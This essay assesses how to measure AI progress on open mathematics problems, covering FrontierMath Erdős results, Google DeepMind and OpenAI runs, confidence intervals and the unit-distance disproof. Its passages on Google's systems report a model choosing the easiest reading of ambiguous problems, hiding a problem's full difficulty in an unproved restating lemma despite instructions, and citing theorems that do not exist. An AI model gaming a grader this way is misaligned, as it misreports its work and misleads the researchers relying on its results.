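OpenAI has begun to publish some of the necessary records. It has been consulting the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent body at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company drew on the group's public recommendations for its October release of hundreds of results. OpenAI put the papers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with procedures for revising and citing them. It is still looking for a community-run site that meets the group's guidelines, and it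 has promised better citations and clearer exposition in future releases.

OpenAI also released summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results and estimated that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The summaries don't explain how the model reached the hundreds of other results, but the release includes statistics on how many problems it attempted.

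## How often does AI succeed when failures are counted?

Few announcements of AI solutions say how many problems the system attempted. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". He also objected that developers often don't disclose what a result cost, how much people helped, or how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that developers don't test different models on the same problems under the same conditions, so outsiders can't tell which model is better or when models first became able to solve a problem.

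OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each of its ten results of August 2026, but the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that it did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. Noam Brown of OpenAI confirmed that the company had tried other major problems and failed, according to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, on the blog thezvi. At $2,000 per problem, the average cost of a solution would be $4,000 if OpenAI tried 20 problems and $200,000 if it tried 1,000.

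Published papers can't show AI's success rate, because people rarely write papers about models that made no progress. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), which catalogues open problems from AI-assisted papers, treats its list as evidence about the kinds of claims people make, not as a definitive count of problems AI has solved. Calculating a success rate requires a record of every problem attempted, including the failures.

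### One attempt at each of 68 conjectures

FrontierMath Erdős fixes its list of problems in advance and reports every failure. Each of the 68 conjectures Bloom chose had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal, and he set no upper limit on difficulty. According to Epoch AI, he estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August 2026.

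Each system gets one attempt per conjecture, which ends when Comparator accepts a proof or disproof, or when the system has spent $300 or worked for 72 hours. The system works without human guidance or internet access, but it has Lean, a computer algebra system and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. These rules address every complaint except contamination, which choosing open problems only partly prevents.

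Epoch AI published the first results on September 1, 2026. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra spent $218 and 15 hours disproving #74, the conjecture about colouring infinite networks, and $247 and 16 hours proving #126.

Problem #126 concerns the primes that divide sums of pairs. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, adding two different ones gives 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7, and the primes that divide at least one of these sums are 2, 3, 5 and 7. In 1934 Erdős and Paul Turán proved that for any n whole numbers, the count of such primes grows at least as fast as log n. Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as √n. For a million numbers, log n is about 14 and √n is 1,000, although both bounds also involve a constant factor.

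The budget directly affected the score. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI calculated Astra's spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, and the attempts that ran out of money had actually used $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore recalculated every cost and counted only solutions that cost $300 or less. This excluded a $405 disproof of #1. With a $405 limit, Astra would have scored 3 of 68, or 4.4%. The correction is imperfect because Astra planned its work around a display that overstated its remaining budget.

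The excluded result may be the most striking of the three. Problem #1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and was probably his oldest problem still open. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that for n numbers, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no such fraction exists.

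A low score may also reflect the difficulty of writing the proof in Lean. OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose. A later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked, as Epoch AI explains.

### What further attempts found

Epoch AI also let Astra try the conjectures again, with larger budgets and changes to the harness. These attempts do not count towards the official score. Including the first run, Astra solved five conjectures at least once:

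| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1, sets whose selections have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #74, colouring infinite networks | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126, primes dividing sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #548, which networks must contain every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
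| #571, how many links a network can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra also made 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, between two and five at each, and all of them failed.

Astra can therefore solve a few of these conjectures reliably and a few others sometimes, and has little or no chance on most of the rest. The 3% score is not its chance of solving any given conjecture. If it had a 3% chance on every attempt, the probability of it solving #74 six times in a row would be less than one in a billion. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six disproofs of #74 contain three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of #126 also contain three.

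Astra may still be able to solve some of the 56. It solved #548 and #571 in only one of three attempts each. If it has a one-in-three chance of solving another conjecture, it will fail all three attempts about 30% of the time.

Counting failures also raises the cost per solution. Astra's two official solutions cost less than $250 each, but the whole run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. That is about 40 times the cost of a successful attempt, which is the figure an announcement would usually give. Adamczewski and Bloom consider $10,000 modest for settling an important open problem, and it may be. Across all attempts, Epoch AI spent over $220,000 to get five solutions, or at least $44,000 each.

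### Seventeen solved by late October

The results page for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark listed solutions to 17 of the 68 conjectures (25%) by October 29, 2026. This is not the score of any system, because the page counts solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and sets no limit on spending or attempts. It lists official runs separately from Epoch AI's other attempts and from solutions found elsewhere. OpenAI released many of the outside solutions together on October 6.

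The 17 include the five conjectures that Astra solved. The other 12 are among the 63 that Astra had failed to solve in Epoch AI's attempts, so those failures gave little idea of how long the conjectures would remain open. The rise from five to 17 also cannot be read as progress by one system. OpenAI's internal model did not have to work within Epoch AI's budget or harness.

None of the new solutions could have been in the training data of the models that Epoch AI had tested by then, because the latest published cutoff for that data was June 2026.

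### Google's two sweeps of the Erdős problems

Google DeepMind has published two larger runs in which the number of problems attempted is known. In the first, in December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues gave the mathematics agent Aletheia all 700 problems then listed as open on Bloom's website (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia wrote its answers in prose, and its built-in AI verifier passed 212 of them as potentially correct. Mathematicians graded those 212 and found 12 too ambiguous to judge.

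| Verdict on the other 200 answers | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct only for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the problem as intended | 13 | 6.5% |

Most of the technically correct answers were therefore useless. Errors or omissions in the website's wording or in Erdős's own papers made some problems too easy. More often, Aletheia interpreted a technical term in a way that didn't match the website's conventions. Feng and colleagues later added that the model tended to interpret ambiguous questions in whichever way made them easiest to answer, even when an expert would have known that this wasn't the intended meaning.

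Only five of the 13 correct answers were new. The other eight were already in the literature. Aletheia had found five of those in existing papers and had apparently rediscovered the other three. The count of new solutions had once been nine, and the later account reduced it to four. Checking whether a solution was new took longer than any other step. The experts judged that none of the new solutions was enough for a research paper by itself.

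The success rate could be 6.5% (13 of the 200 graded answers), 1.9% (13 of all 700 problems) or 0.6% (four new solutions out of 700). The 0.6% figure comes closest to what people usually mean by solving an open problem, though it may be slightly too low because nobody checked the 488 answers that the AI verifier did not pass, and a few may have been right. The base model was also weaker than the one Google had a month later.

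The second run avoided most of the grading by using Lean. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) tried all 353 Erdős statements then in Google DeepMind's library. In each episode, a Gemini model edits a Lean file, reads the error messages and tries again. It can also pass smaller steps to AlphaProof. The system keeps a pool of unfinished proofs, has other models rank them and builds on the promising ones. It stops if it has no proof after 3,000 episodes.

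The system solved nine of the 353 statements, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. If every attempt, including the failures, cost $300, each solution cost nearly $12,000, close to the $10,000 for Astra. The system also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences, or 8.9%.

The library lists parts and variants of a problem separately, and Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements belong to only seven problems. Of these, the system had unambiguously settled four. Whether it settled a fifth, #741, depends on what Erdős meant by "density". For #12, the system settled two of three parts. For #138, about sets of numbers that must contain evenly spaced members, it proved only a variant, and the main question is now one of the 68 in FrontierMath Erdős.

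Tsoukalas and colleagues also examined some of the failures. The system often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words. Telling it not to do this did not stop it. In other cases it left a lemma unproved on the grounds that the lemma was a known theorem, but no such theorem existed. Lean caught both kinds of failure because the proofs were incomplete.

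A simpler version of the system, without AlphaProof or the shared pool, later solved the same nine statements, though it cost more on the hardest ones. The researchers ran it only on problems they already knew the full system could solve, so this result doesn't show that the simpler version would have the same success rate.

### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

The largest known count of attempted problems comes from OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026. OpenAI's internal model had attempted about 4,000 research problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 722 papers on 372 problems. OpenAI presented 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. It supplied a complete Lean proof for 42% of the 372.

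The success rate again depends on what counts:

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any result in the release | 372 | 9% |
| A full solution | About 234 | 6% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | About 156 | 4% |

The results are impressive despite the model's failures. Leech and colleagues consider at least three of them worthy of a Fields Medal. One is a step towards the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians already knew that the zeta function's zeros, apart from those at −2, −4 and so on, have real parts between 0 and 1. Within that range, they could rule out only a thin region at each edge, which narrows as the imaginary part grows. The model proved that the real parts of these zeros are at most 7/8 and therefore, by symmetry, at least 1/8.

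By October 10, four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 372 proofs, less than 1%, and repaired 14. But four days is a short time for mathematicians to read 722 papers. More than half of the results had no complete Lean proof, and no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

The release addresses some of Tao's complaints by giving the number of problems attempted and an average cost. OpenAI also said, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026), that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, which leaves little room for human help during the work. However, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, and the zeta result did not come from its standard procedure.

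The average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result leaves out the failures. Leech and colleagues guess, very roughly, that three hours cost between $100 and $1,000. The model attempted about 11 problems for each result in the release. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the cost per result, including failures, was between about $1,100 and $11,000.

The known rates are all low:

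| Run | Attempted | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, December 2025 | 700 problems listed as open | 4 apparently new, 9 already in print | 0.6% new |
| Google's Lean system, published in May 2026 | 353 Erdős statements | 9 | 2.5% |
| The same Lean system | 492 conjectures about number sequences | 44 | 8.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, reported in September 2026 | 68 difficult Erdős conjectures | 2 | 2.9% |
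| OpenAI's internal model, October 2026 | About 4,000 research problems | About 234 in full | 6% |

The problems differ too much to rank the systems by these rates. Astra's 2.9% is close to the Lean system's 2.5%, but Astra's result is much more impressive. Bloom picked Astra's 68 problems for their difficulty from those still unsolved in August, while the Lean system's 353 statements were simply the ones that volunteers and Google had translated into Lean.

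### How much two successes can show

With so few successes, luck has a large effect on the score. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit a result reasonably well. The exact interval is 0.4% to 10.2% for Astra, which solved two of the 68 conjectures, and 0% to 5.3% for a system that solved none. A system with a true success rate of 5.3% would still fail on all 68 about one time in 40.

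The two ranges overlap, so the scores alone do not establish that Astra is better than, for example, Claude Fable 5.1. Fisher's exact test makes the comparison directly. Suppose the two systems are equally good. Together they made 136 attempts, 68 each, and two of those succeeded. The probability that both successes fell to Astra by chance is

68/136 × 67/135 ≈ 0.25.

Researchers usually want this probability, the one-sided p-value, to be below 0.05. Astra would have needed five solutions to meet that threshold against a system with none, since four would have given 0.06.

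The other four systems failed on all 272 of their attempts, but even this is weak evidence that Astra is better. If the two successes had fallen at random among all 340 attempts, the probability that Astra would get both is 68/340 × 67/339, or about 0.04. Since nobody had named Astra as the likely winner beforehand, the relevant probability is that any one of the five systems would get both, which is five times as large, or about 0.20.

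Repeated attempts on the few conjectures that some system can solve are better evidence than the overall score. Astra solved #74 in the official run and again in all five further attempts, while each of the other four systems tried it once and failed. If all five systems had the same chance of solving #74, the five successes among the nine attempts other than Astra's official run would all be Astra's only one time in 126. Changes to the harness complicate the comparison, but a larger budget does not explain the difference, since every solution to #74 cost less than $300.

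Luck also makes progress look uneven. If every model in a series had a 3% chance of solving each of 68 conjectures, about 13% of the models would solve none, and about 15% would solve four or more. Scores could go from 0% to 6% and back with no change in ability.

A longer list would help, but it would need about 760 conjectures to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a system that solves 3% of them and one that solves 1%. Bloom's website had only 652 open problems in August.

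Precision is less of a problem for OpenAI's release. If we treat the 4,000 problems as a random sample, the 372 results give a confidence interval of about 8.4% to 10.2% for the success rate. Counting only results with complete Lean proofs makes a much larger difference, lowering the rate from 9% to 4%.

### When one idea solves several problems

All these calculations assume that success on one conjecture is independent of success on the others. Bloom tried to choose conjectures that don't follow from one another, but some share a subject. Seven of the 68 concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers where no two pairs have the same sum. For example, 1, 2, 3, 4 is not a Sidon set because 1 + 4 = 2 + 3.

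A single new insight about Sidon sets might settle all seven conjectures about them, though Adamczewski and Bloom would find that surprising. Solving all seven would add 10 percentage points to a system's score, more than three times Astra's score. Suppose again that each conjecture has a 3% chance of being solved. If all 68 are independent, a system will solve seven or more in about one run in 240. If the seven Sidon conjectures are always either all solved or all missed, it will solve seven or more in about one run in 30. The expected score is the same in both cases, but the score in the second case is as uncertain as one based on only 42 independent conjectures.

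The three conjectures about colouring the plane are more strictly connected. Each proposes a different number of colours, so proving one would disprove the other two, and a single discovery would count as three solutions.

Some of OpenAI's October results also depend on others. Leech and colleagues describe one about equations such as y² = x³ − 2. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can tell, for every equation of this kind, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The model's paper extends this to solutions in fractions, but its proof relies on two other results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed by October 10. If either of those proofs had an error that OpenAI could not repair, this proof would fail too.

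## Can the number of problems solved measure progress?

A success rate requires a record of failures, which most announcements leave out. Tracking the number of open problems that AI has solved would be simpler, and anyone can do it from public announcements. If the problems are well chosen, mathematicians also wanted the answers. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary* on its collection of unsolved problems, Dan Romik calls a problem's open status an honest signal of its difficulty.

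The total also has no foreseeable limit. Tao (2026) observes in *Math 2.0* that most problems at the frontier of mathematics remain unsolved even after enormous spending on computing, and that there is no limit to the number or difficulty of problems.

### Counts that people have tried

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes AI as superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. The post points to dozens of problems that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, had solved in the previous few months. Such a total depends on whether joint solutions count, which also changed Epoch AI's figures.

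*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* is a larger and more systematic count. Three researchers had an AI model read 32,944 mathematics papers posted on arXiv between March 1 and August 20, 2026. In the papers that disclosed a substantive mathematical contribution from AI, the model found 717 records of named open problems. It labelled 510 of them fully resolved, 329 by a proof and 181 by a disproof or counterexample. The labels are based on each paper's own claims, and nobody checked the mathematics.

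Some records are clearly not new solutions. The oldest problem listed as resolved is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Trygve Nagell proved in 1948. The AI systems named in that record include Aristotle, which writes Lean proofs, so the paper probably formalized a known result. Three of the 50 oldest entries come from one paper.

A count taken from papers also rises when more mathematicians use AI, even if the models stay the same. The number of papers with a substantive AI contribution grew from 73 in March to 470 in July. Better models probably explain part of that growth, but the count doesn't show how much.

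### More attempts, more solutions

The effect of extra attempts is easy to calculate. Suppose a model has probability pᵢ of solving problem i in one attempt and makes kᵢ independent attempts. It fails every time with probability (1 − pᵢ)^kᵢ, so the expected number of problems solved is

Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^kᵢ],

where Σ means adding up the results for all the problems. For 1,000 problems with a 1% chance each, one attempt per problem gives 10 solutions on average. Ten attempts per problem give about 96, with the same model.

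| Attempts per problem | Expected solutions, 1% chance per attempt | Expected solutions, 2% chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 96 | 183 |
| 100 | 634 | 867 |

A company that runs the weaker model ten times per problem can therefore announce almost five times as many solutions as one that runs the better model once.

Models with very different abilities can also get the same count from a single pass. A model that solves ten of 1,000 problems might have a 1% chance of solving each problem, or it might solve the same ten every time and never solve the rest. More attempts would add many solutions in the first case and none in the second. Repeated attempts raised GPT-6 Astra's total on FrontierMath Erdős from two to five, a result somewhere between these two cases.

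The number of problems solved is a reasonable measure of how much mathematics AI produces, since mathematics gains as much from a proof found on the tenth attempt as from one found on the first. But that number can grow because companies spend more, so it is a poor measure of how much the models have improved.

### Importance and difficulty

Thomas Bloom used to criticise the use of the problems on his website as a benchmark. They vary hugely in difficulty, importance and how much people had already worked on them, but counting solutions gives a forgotten question the same weight as a famous one. That is why he hand-picked the problems for FrontierMath Erdős.

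His criticism does not apply to every AI solution. Adamczewski and Bloom single out problems #90 (the unit-distance conjecture), #146 and #183, which were famous in their fields and the subject of numerous papers. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's October release includes apparent solutions to 90 of the 500 problems that an AI ranked highest in all of mathematics. That is 18%, compared with results on about 9% of all the problems OpenAI tried, so its model did not succeed only on obscure questions. However, the AI's ranking may be unreliable, and important problems are not always hard.

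Another objection is that AI solves the easiest problems first, so early growth may not last. Daniel Litt, who sits on Epoch AI's editorial board with Bloom and Romik, expected a burst of mostly easy solutions to problems in Epoch's collection, then a lull. Bloom expected a batch of solutions after each new model, with long gaps between batches. If they are right, a count that stays flat for a few months is weak evidence that AI has stopped improving.

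People can also decide, once AI has solved a problem, that it must have been easy. A contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) bet in May that AI would soon solve many problems that mathematicians would struggle to dismiss as easy. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November support that bet.

Bloom doubts that any single number can measure progress. He would ask whether the methods are new and whether they help to solve other problems. Within days of the unit-distance disproof, mathematicians had used related techniques on other important problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). But for many results, Bloom warns, the answers to these questions may take years or decades to emerge, which is far too slow for comparing models.

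A rising count of solved problems also may not mean that people understand more mathematics. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) reports a common view among mathematicians that proofs have always been a proxy for their real goal, human understanding. When proofs were scarce, finding one usually meant that somebody had understood something. An AI system can now produce a proof that nobody understands, so the number of solved problems can rise much faster than understanding. Sanderson proposes giving academic credit for explanations that show where an idea comes from.

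### A changing pool

Solved problems leave the pool, and those that remain tend to be harder. Suppose a pool has 1,000 open problems, and a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 and a 1% chance of solving each of the other 900. The model solves about 59 on its first pass but only about 34 on its second, because half of the easy problems have already been solved. If a new model that is twice as likely to solve each hard problem made the second pass instead, it would solve about 43, so it would look worse than the old model did on its first pass.

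A system also gets no credit for solving a problem second. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) describes how Anthropic released a proof in late November that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture related to the P versus NP problem, and OpenAI released its own proof hours later. A count of solved problems would go up by one, although both companies had shown they could solve it.

Companies also choose which problems to attempt and which results to announce. Leech and colleagues compare the 9% rate in OpenAI's October release with a rate of 45% from an earlier announcement. The October problems were probably harder, or OpenAI had selected the earlier ones differently, since its models are unlikely to have become five times worse.

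Finally, anyone can make up a new problem. Of the 329 records in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* that include a date, 36 concern problems posed in 2026. A new problem may be a good one, but a company could raise its count by posing problems it expected its model to solve. A minimum age, such as Epoch AI's ten years, would prevent this, but it would also keep every new problem out of the count for a decade.

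### Running out of good problems

In a Mathstodon post on September 8, Tao (2026) warned that AI users were mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". He compared mathematics to a country surrounded by ocean but short of drinking water. Anybody can ask for the 10^10^10th digit of π, but the answer would teach mathematicians nothing. A good problem is likely to reveal a connection or an insight, and is neither too easy nor hopeless with known techniques.

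Bloom's commentary suggests one reason for optimism: every solved problem leaves a harder variant behind. The variants will ensure there are always more problems to count, but some will be far too hard to be useful and others will interest nobody. Finding the good ones takes judgement and may take longer than solving the originals did.

In the same thread, Tao writes that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem began this way. Mathematicians may respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves, which Tao says would reverse centuries of open science.

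Secrecy would also damage future tests. Fewer new problems would reach public lists, which would increasingly consist of old ones that AI systems had already failed to solve. Organisers would find it harder to confirm that a problem was still open, because somebody might have an unpublished solution. They could ask mathematicians to contribute private problems, as First Proof does, but First Proof's contributors have already solved theirs. Contributors of unsolved problems would risk the AI system solving them first.

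Tao complains that there is no clear boundary between the problems AI can solve and those it cannot, partly because companies do not publish their negative results. If they did, mathematicians would know which problems AI was unlikely to solve before them, and organisers would know which ones they could still use to distinguish between models.

### Other ways to keep score

A fixed list with a fixed budget, as in FrontierMath Erdős, prevents a company from adding attempts or switching to easier problems. It is the best available method for comparing models released at about the same time. It works less well over several years, because the list shrinks. Seventeen of the 68 conjectures had been solved by October 29, so a model trained after that date could be tested fairly on only the other 51, which are probably harder on average. A budget in dollars also buys more computing as prices fall,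 so scores could rise even if the models did not improve.

Giving partial credit yields more information from a short list of problems than counting only the solved ones. In OpenProblemBench, Li and colleagues had AI judges sort unsuccessful answers into trivial, nontrivial and breakthrough progress. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 often made substantive progress on problems they did not solve. A count of solved problems would score these attempts as zero. However, the grades depend on AI judges, which do not always agree.

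Another option is to weight each solution by its notability tier. This would have been informative when Epoch AI's collection held 50 problems and AI had solved three, mostly on the less interesting side, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. But nobody knows how many minor results are worth one major one. Suppose one system solves a single Breakthrough and another solves ten Moderately Interesting problems. The second system wins by 10 to 8 if the four tiers are worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 points, but the first wins by 1,000 to 10 if they are worth 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Reporting the number of solutions in each tier avoids having to choose weights. Erdős's cash prizes are another set of weights, since they reflected how hard or important he thought a problem was, but many of his best problems have no prize.

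Cost per solution corrects for repeated attempts. If each attempt costs $300 and has a 1% chance of success, and the company stops once it has solved a problem, a solution costs $30,000 on average however many attempts the company allows. The figure still depends on how hard the problems are. In the example with 100 easy problems and 900 hard ones, a solution costs about $5,100 on the first pass and $8,300 on the second, because fewer easy problems remain. A company can also lower the figure by cutting prices or attempting only easy problems. Cost per solution is therefore most useful on a fixed list of problems. It also leaves out the time experts spend working out what a proof means.

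Newspaper reports often mention how long a problem had been open. Herbst adds up these times and gets 26,000 years, "answered or claimed in nineteen months". That total could come from about 156 problems as old as the Riemann hypothesis or from 2,600 that had been open for ten years. Adding up the years has most of the faults of a raw count, and it gives extra weight to old problems that hardly anyone had tried.

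Age may not even be a good guide to difficulty. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, describes a study of conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, which estimated how many remained unsolved a given number of years after somebody posed them. The results fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years:

S(t) = 2^(−t/117),

where S(t) is the share still unsolved after t years. On such a curve, a conjecture that has been open for a century is no less likely to fall next year than one that has been open for a decade. If old conjectures were generally harder, the curve would flatten out. The evidence is limited, because the study had little data on very old conjectures, and people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it.

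The same curve gives a rough human rate to compare AI with. A half-life of 117 years means that mathematicians solve about 0.6% of open conjectures each year. At that rate, of Bloom's 68 conjectures, they would solve about 0.4 in a year, or 0.07 in two months. In roughly the two months after Epoch AI published the list, 17 were solved, about 250 times as many. Wikipedia's conjectures may be unusually hard, which would make this estimate of the human rate too low. But even with a half-life of only ten years, mathematicians would have solved fewer than one of the 68 in two months.

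This is much stronger evidence of a change than the raw number 17. However, the solutions did not all come from one model, and the historical rate is not adjusted for the number of mathematicians working on each conjecture.

A more direct measure would be how long a person would need to solve the same problem. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* defines vastly superhuman mathematics as the ability to prove or disprove, within a few hours, anything a human mathematician could settle in about ten years. Even a system that good would make uneven progress on open problems, because some are slightly beyond human reach and others are far beyond it. The time a person would need for an unsolved problem is also only a guess.

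## Do solved open problems show that AI can soon run research itself?

After its model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) argued in its announcement that a model that can hold a long argument together and connect distant ideas should also be useful in biology, physics and engineering. The company predicted that AI would soon take "a very serious role in the creative parts of research", above all in AI research itself.

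Getting from solved problems to automated research takes three premises:

- Solving open problems requires new ideas.
- The ability carries over to fields where checking an answer is slow or expensive.
- Problem-solving is the main bottleneck in research.

### What Erdős believed about distances

Nine dots can form eight pairs exactly an inch apart if they are placed in a straight row, and 12 if they are placed in a three-by-three grid. In 1946 Erdős asked how fast the largest possible number of such pairs grows as the number of dots increases.

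He found that a grid does better if the target distance is longer than the spacing. In a grid of whole-number points, a step of a across and b up has length √65 if a² + b² = 65. Since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², there are 16 such steps, counting every order and direction. Most points in a large grid therefore have 16 neighbours at that distance, and shrinking the whole grid makes the distance 1. Multiplying 65 by another suitable prime doubles the number of steps, so 5 × 13 × 17 gives 32. But the steps also get longer, and the grid has to grow to fit them. With n points, Erdős got about

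n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. He conjectured that this always happens. For any fixed δ above 0, a large enough set of n points should have fewer than n^(1 + δ) pairs.

Erdős offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. Bloom thinks most people who worked on the conjecture tried to prove it, because Erdős so consistently believed it was true. In April 2026, Bloom listed it among his top ten Erdős problems, partly to show that not all Erdős problems were trivial. OpenAI announced the disproof a month later.

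### The method from number theory

The model found arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for a fixed δ. It used algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the whole numbers. Erdős's grid is a simple example. Each point (a, b) can be written as the complex number a + bi, and among these numbers 5 is no longer prime, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). Splits like this produce the extra steps. In a number system of higher degree, which takes more coordinates to describe, a single prime can split into many more factors.

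Terence Tao gives a rough calculation in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), on his blog What's new. Take a number system of degree D and t ordinary primes, each of size about T. Then, approximately,

number of points: n = T^(Dt/2)

neighbours of each point: 2^(Dt/2) = n^(log 2/log T)

number of pairs: n^(1 + log 2/log T).

Erdős kept the degree D at 2 and used more and more primes. These primes had to get larger, so T grew and the exponent fell towards 1. The model kept the primes fixed and increased the degree, which keeps the exponent above 1. Projecting the high-dimensional grid onto the plane gives points that can be drawn on a page.

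This calculation assumes that numbers in the larger system factor almost as neatly as ordinary ones, but they often don't, and a bad enough failure would cancel the gain. The model controlled this failure by using infinite towers of number systems that Golod and Shafarevich had shown how to build. Number theorists knew these towers well, but nobody had successfully applied them to this problem.

### What people added

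The model's proof gave no value for δ. Nine mathematicians simplified the argument in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* and got about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. One of them, Sawin, sharpened every step in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) and reached 0.014. *Erdős unit distance exponent*, an online table of records, lists a value of 0.0358 reported by about May 25 by a contributor called Naslund, working with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. It marks every improvement after Sawin's as unverified. Mathematicians have known since 1984 that the exponent, 1 + δ, cannot exceed 4/3, so δ is at most 1/3.

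The approach also led to a counterexample to the sum-product conjecture, which concerns how many different sums and how many different products two members of a set of n numbers can make, allowing a number to pair with itself. The set 1, 2, 3, 4 has 7 sums and 9 products, while 1, 2, 4, 8 has 10 sums and 7 products. According to the conjecture, at least one of the counts must be close to n² for large sets. Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, built sets for which both counts stay well below that. They credit the AI result with inspiring them to try number systems of large degree, but say that people came up with all the main ideas. GPT-5.5 Pro contributed one short lemma. The conjecture remains open for whole numbers, the case that interested Erdős most.

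On a related problem, *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Pro alone with the "decisive new idea" that improved an exponent from 4/5 to 2/3, the best possible value.

### Was the idea new?

OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". In July, Epoch AI similarly wrote that even AI's most impressive achievements had applied known techniques, and that developing a new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step forward.

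Applying a known technique can still be difficult. Sawin explains that the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one larger number system and take more and more points from it. This gives exactly Erdős's bound whichever system one picks, so there is no hint that a sequence of growing systems would do better. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of letting the number system's degree grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the nine would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they did studying the model's. They had no reason to look, since almost everybody believed the conjecture.

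Tim Gowers at first misheard the news and spent an evening thinking that AI had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that AI had disproved it. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but a proof seemed to need a major new idea.

Gowers suggests a way to make this distinction more precise. Suppose an expert needs k bits of hints to find a proof, where one bit might say whether to look for a proof or a counterexample. Without the hints, the expert could try all 2^k possible sequences of them. The difficulty is then roughly

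2^k + t,

where t is the time needed to finish the proof once the hints are right. Ten bits allow about a thousand sequences, which a patient machine could work through, but 40 bits allow about a trillion. Gowers guesses that the unit-distance disproof needed few hints, and that the proof of a related Erdős conjecture by Larry Guth and Nets Katz needed many more. He calls this wild speculation, and nobody has measured k for either proof.

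He was reassured by the difference between proofs and counterexamples, but later results have made it less reassuring. According to Leech and colleagues, only 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release are counterexamples. The Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude settled in November, required a proof, although Alpöge set the direction.

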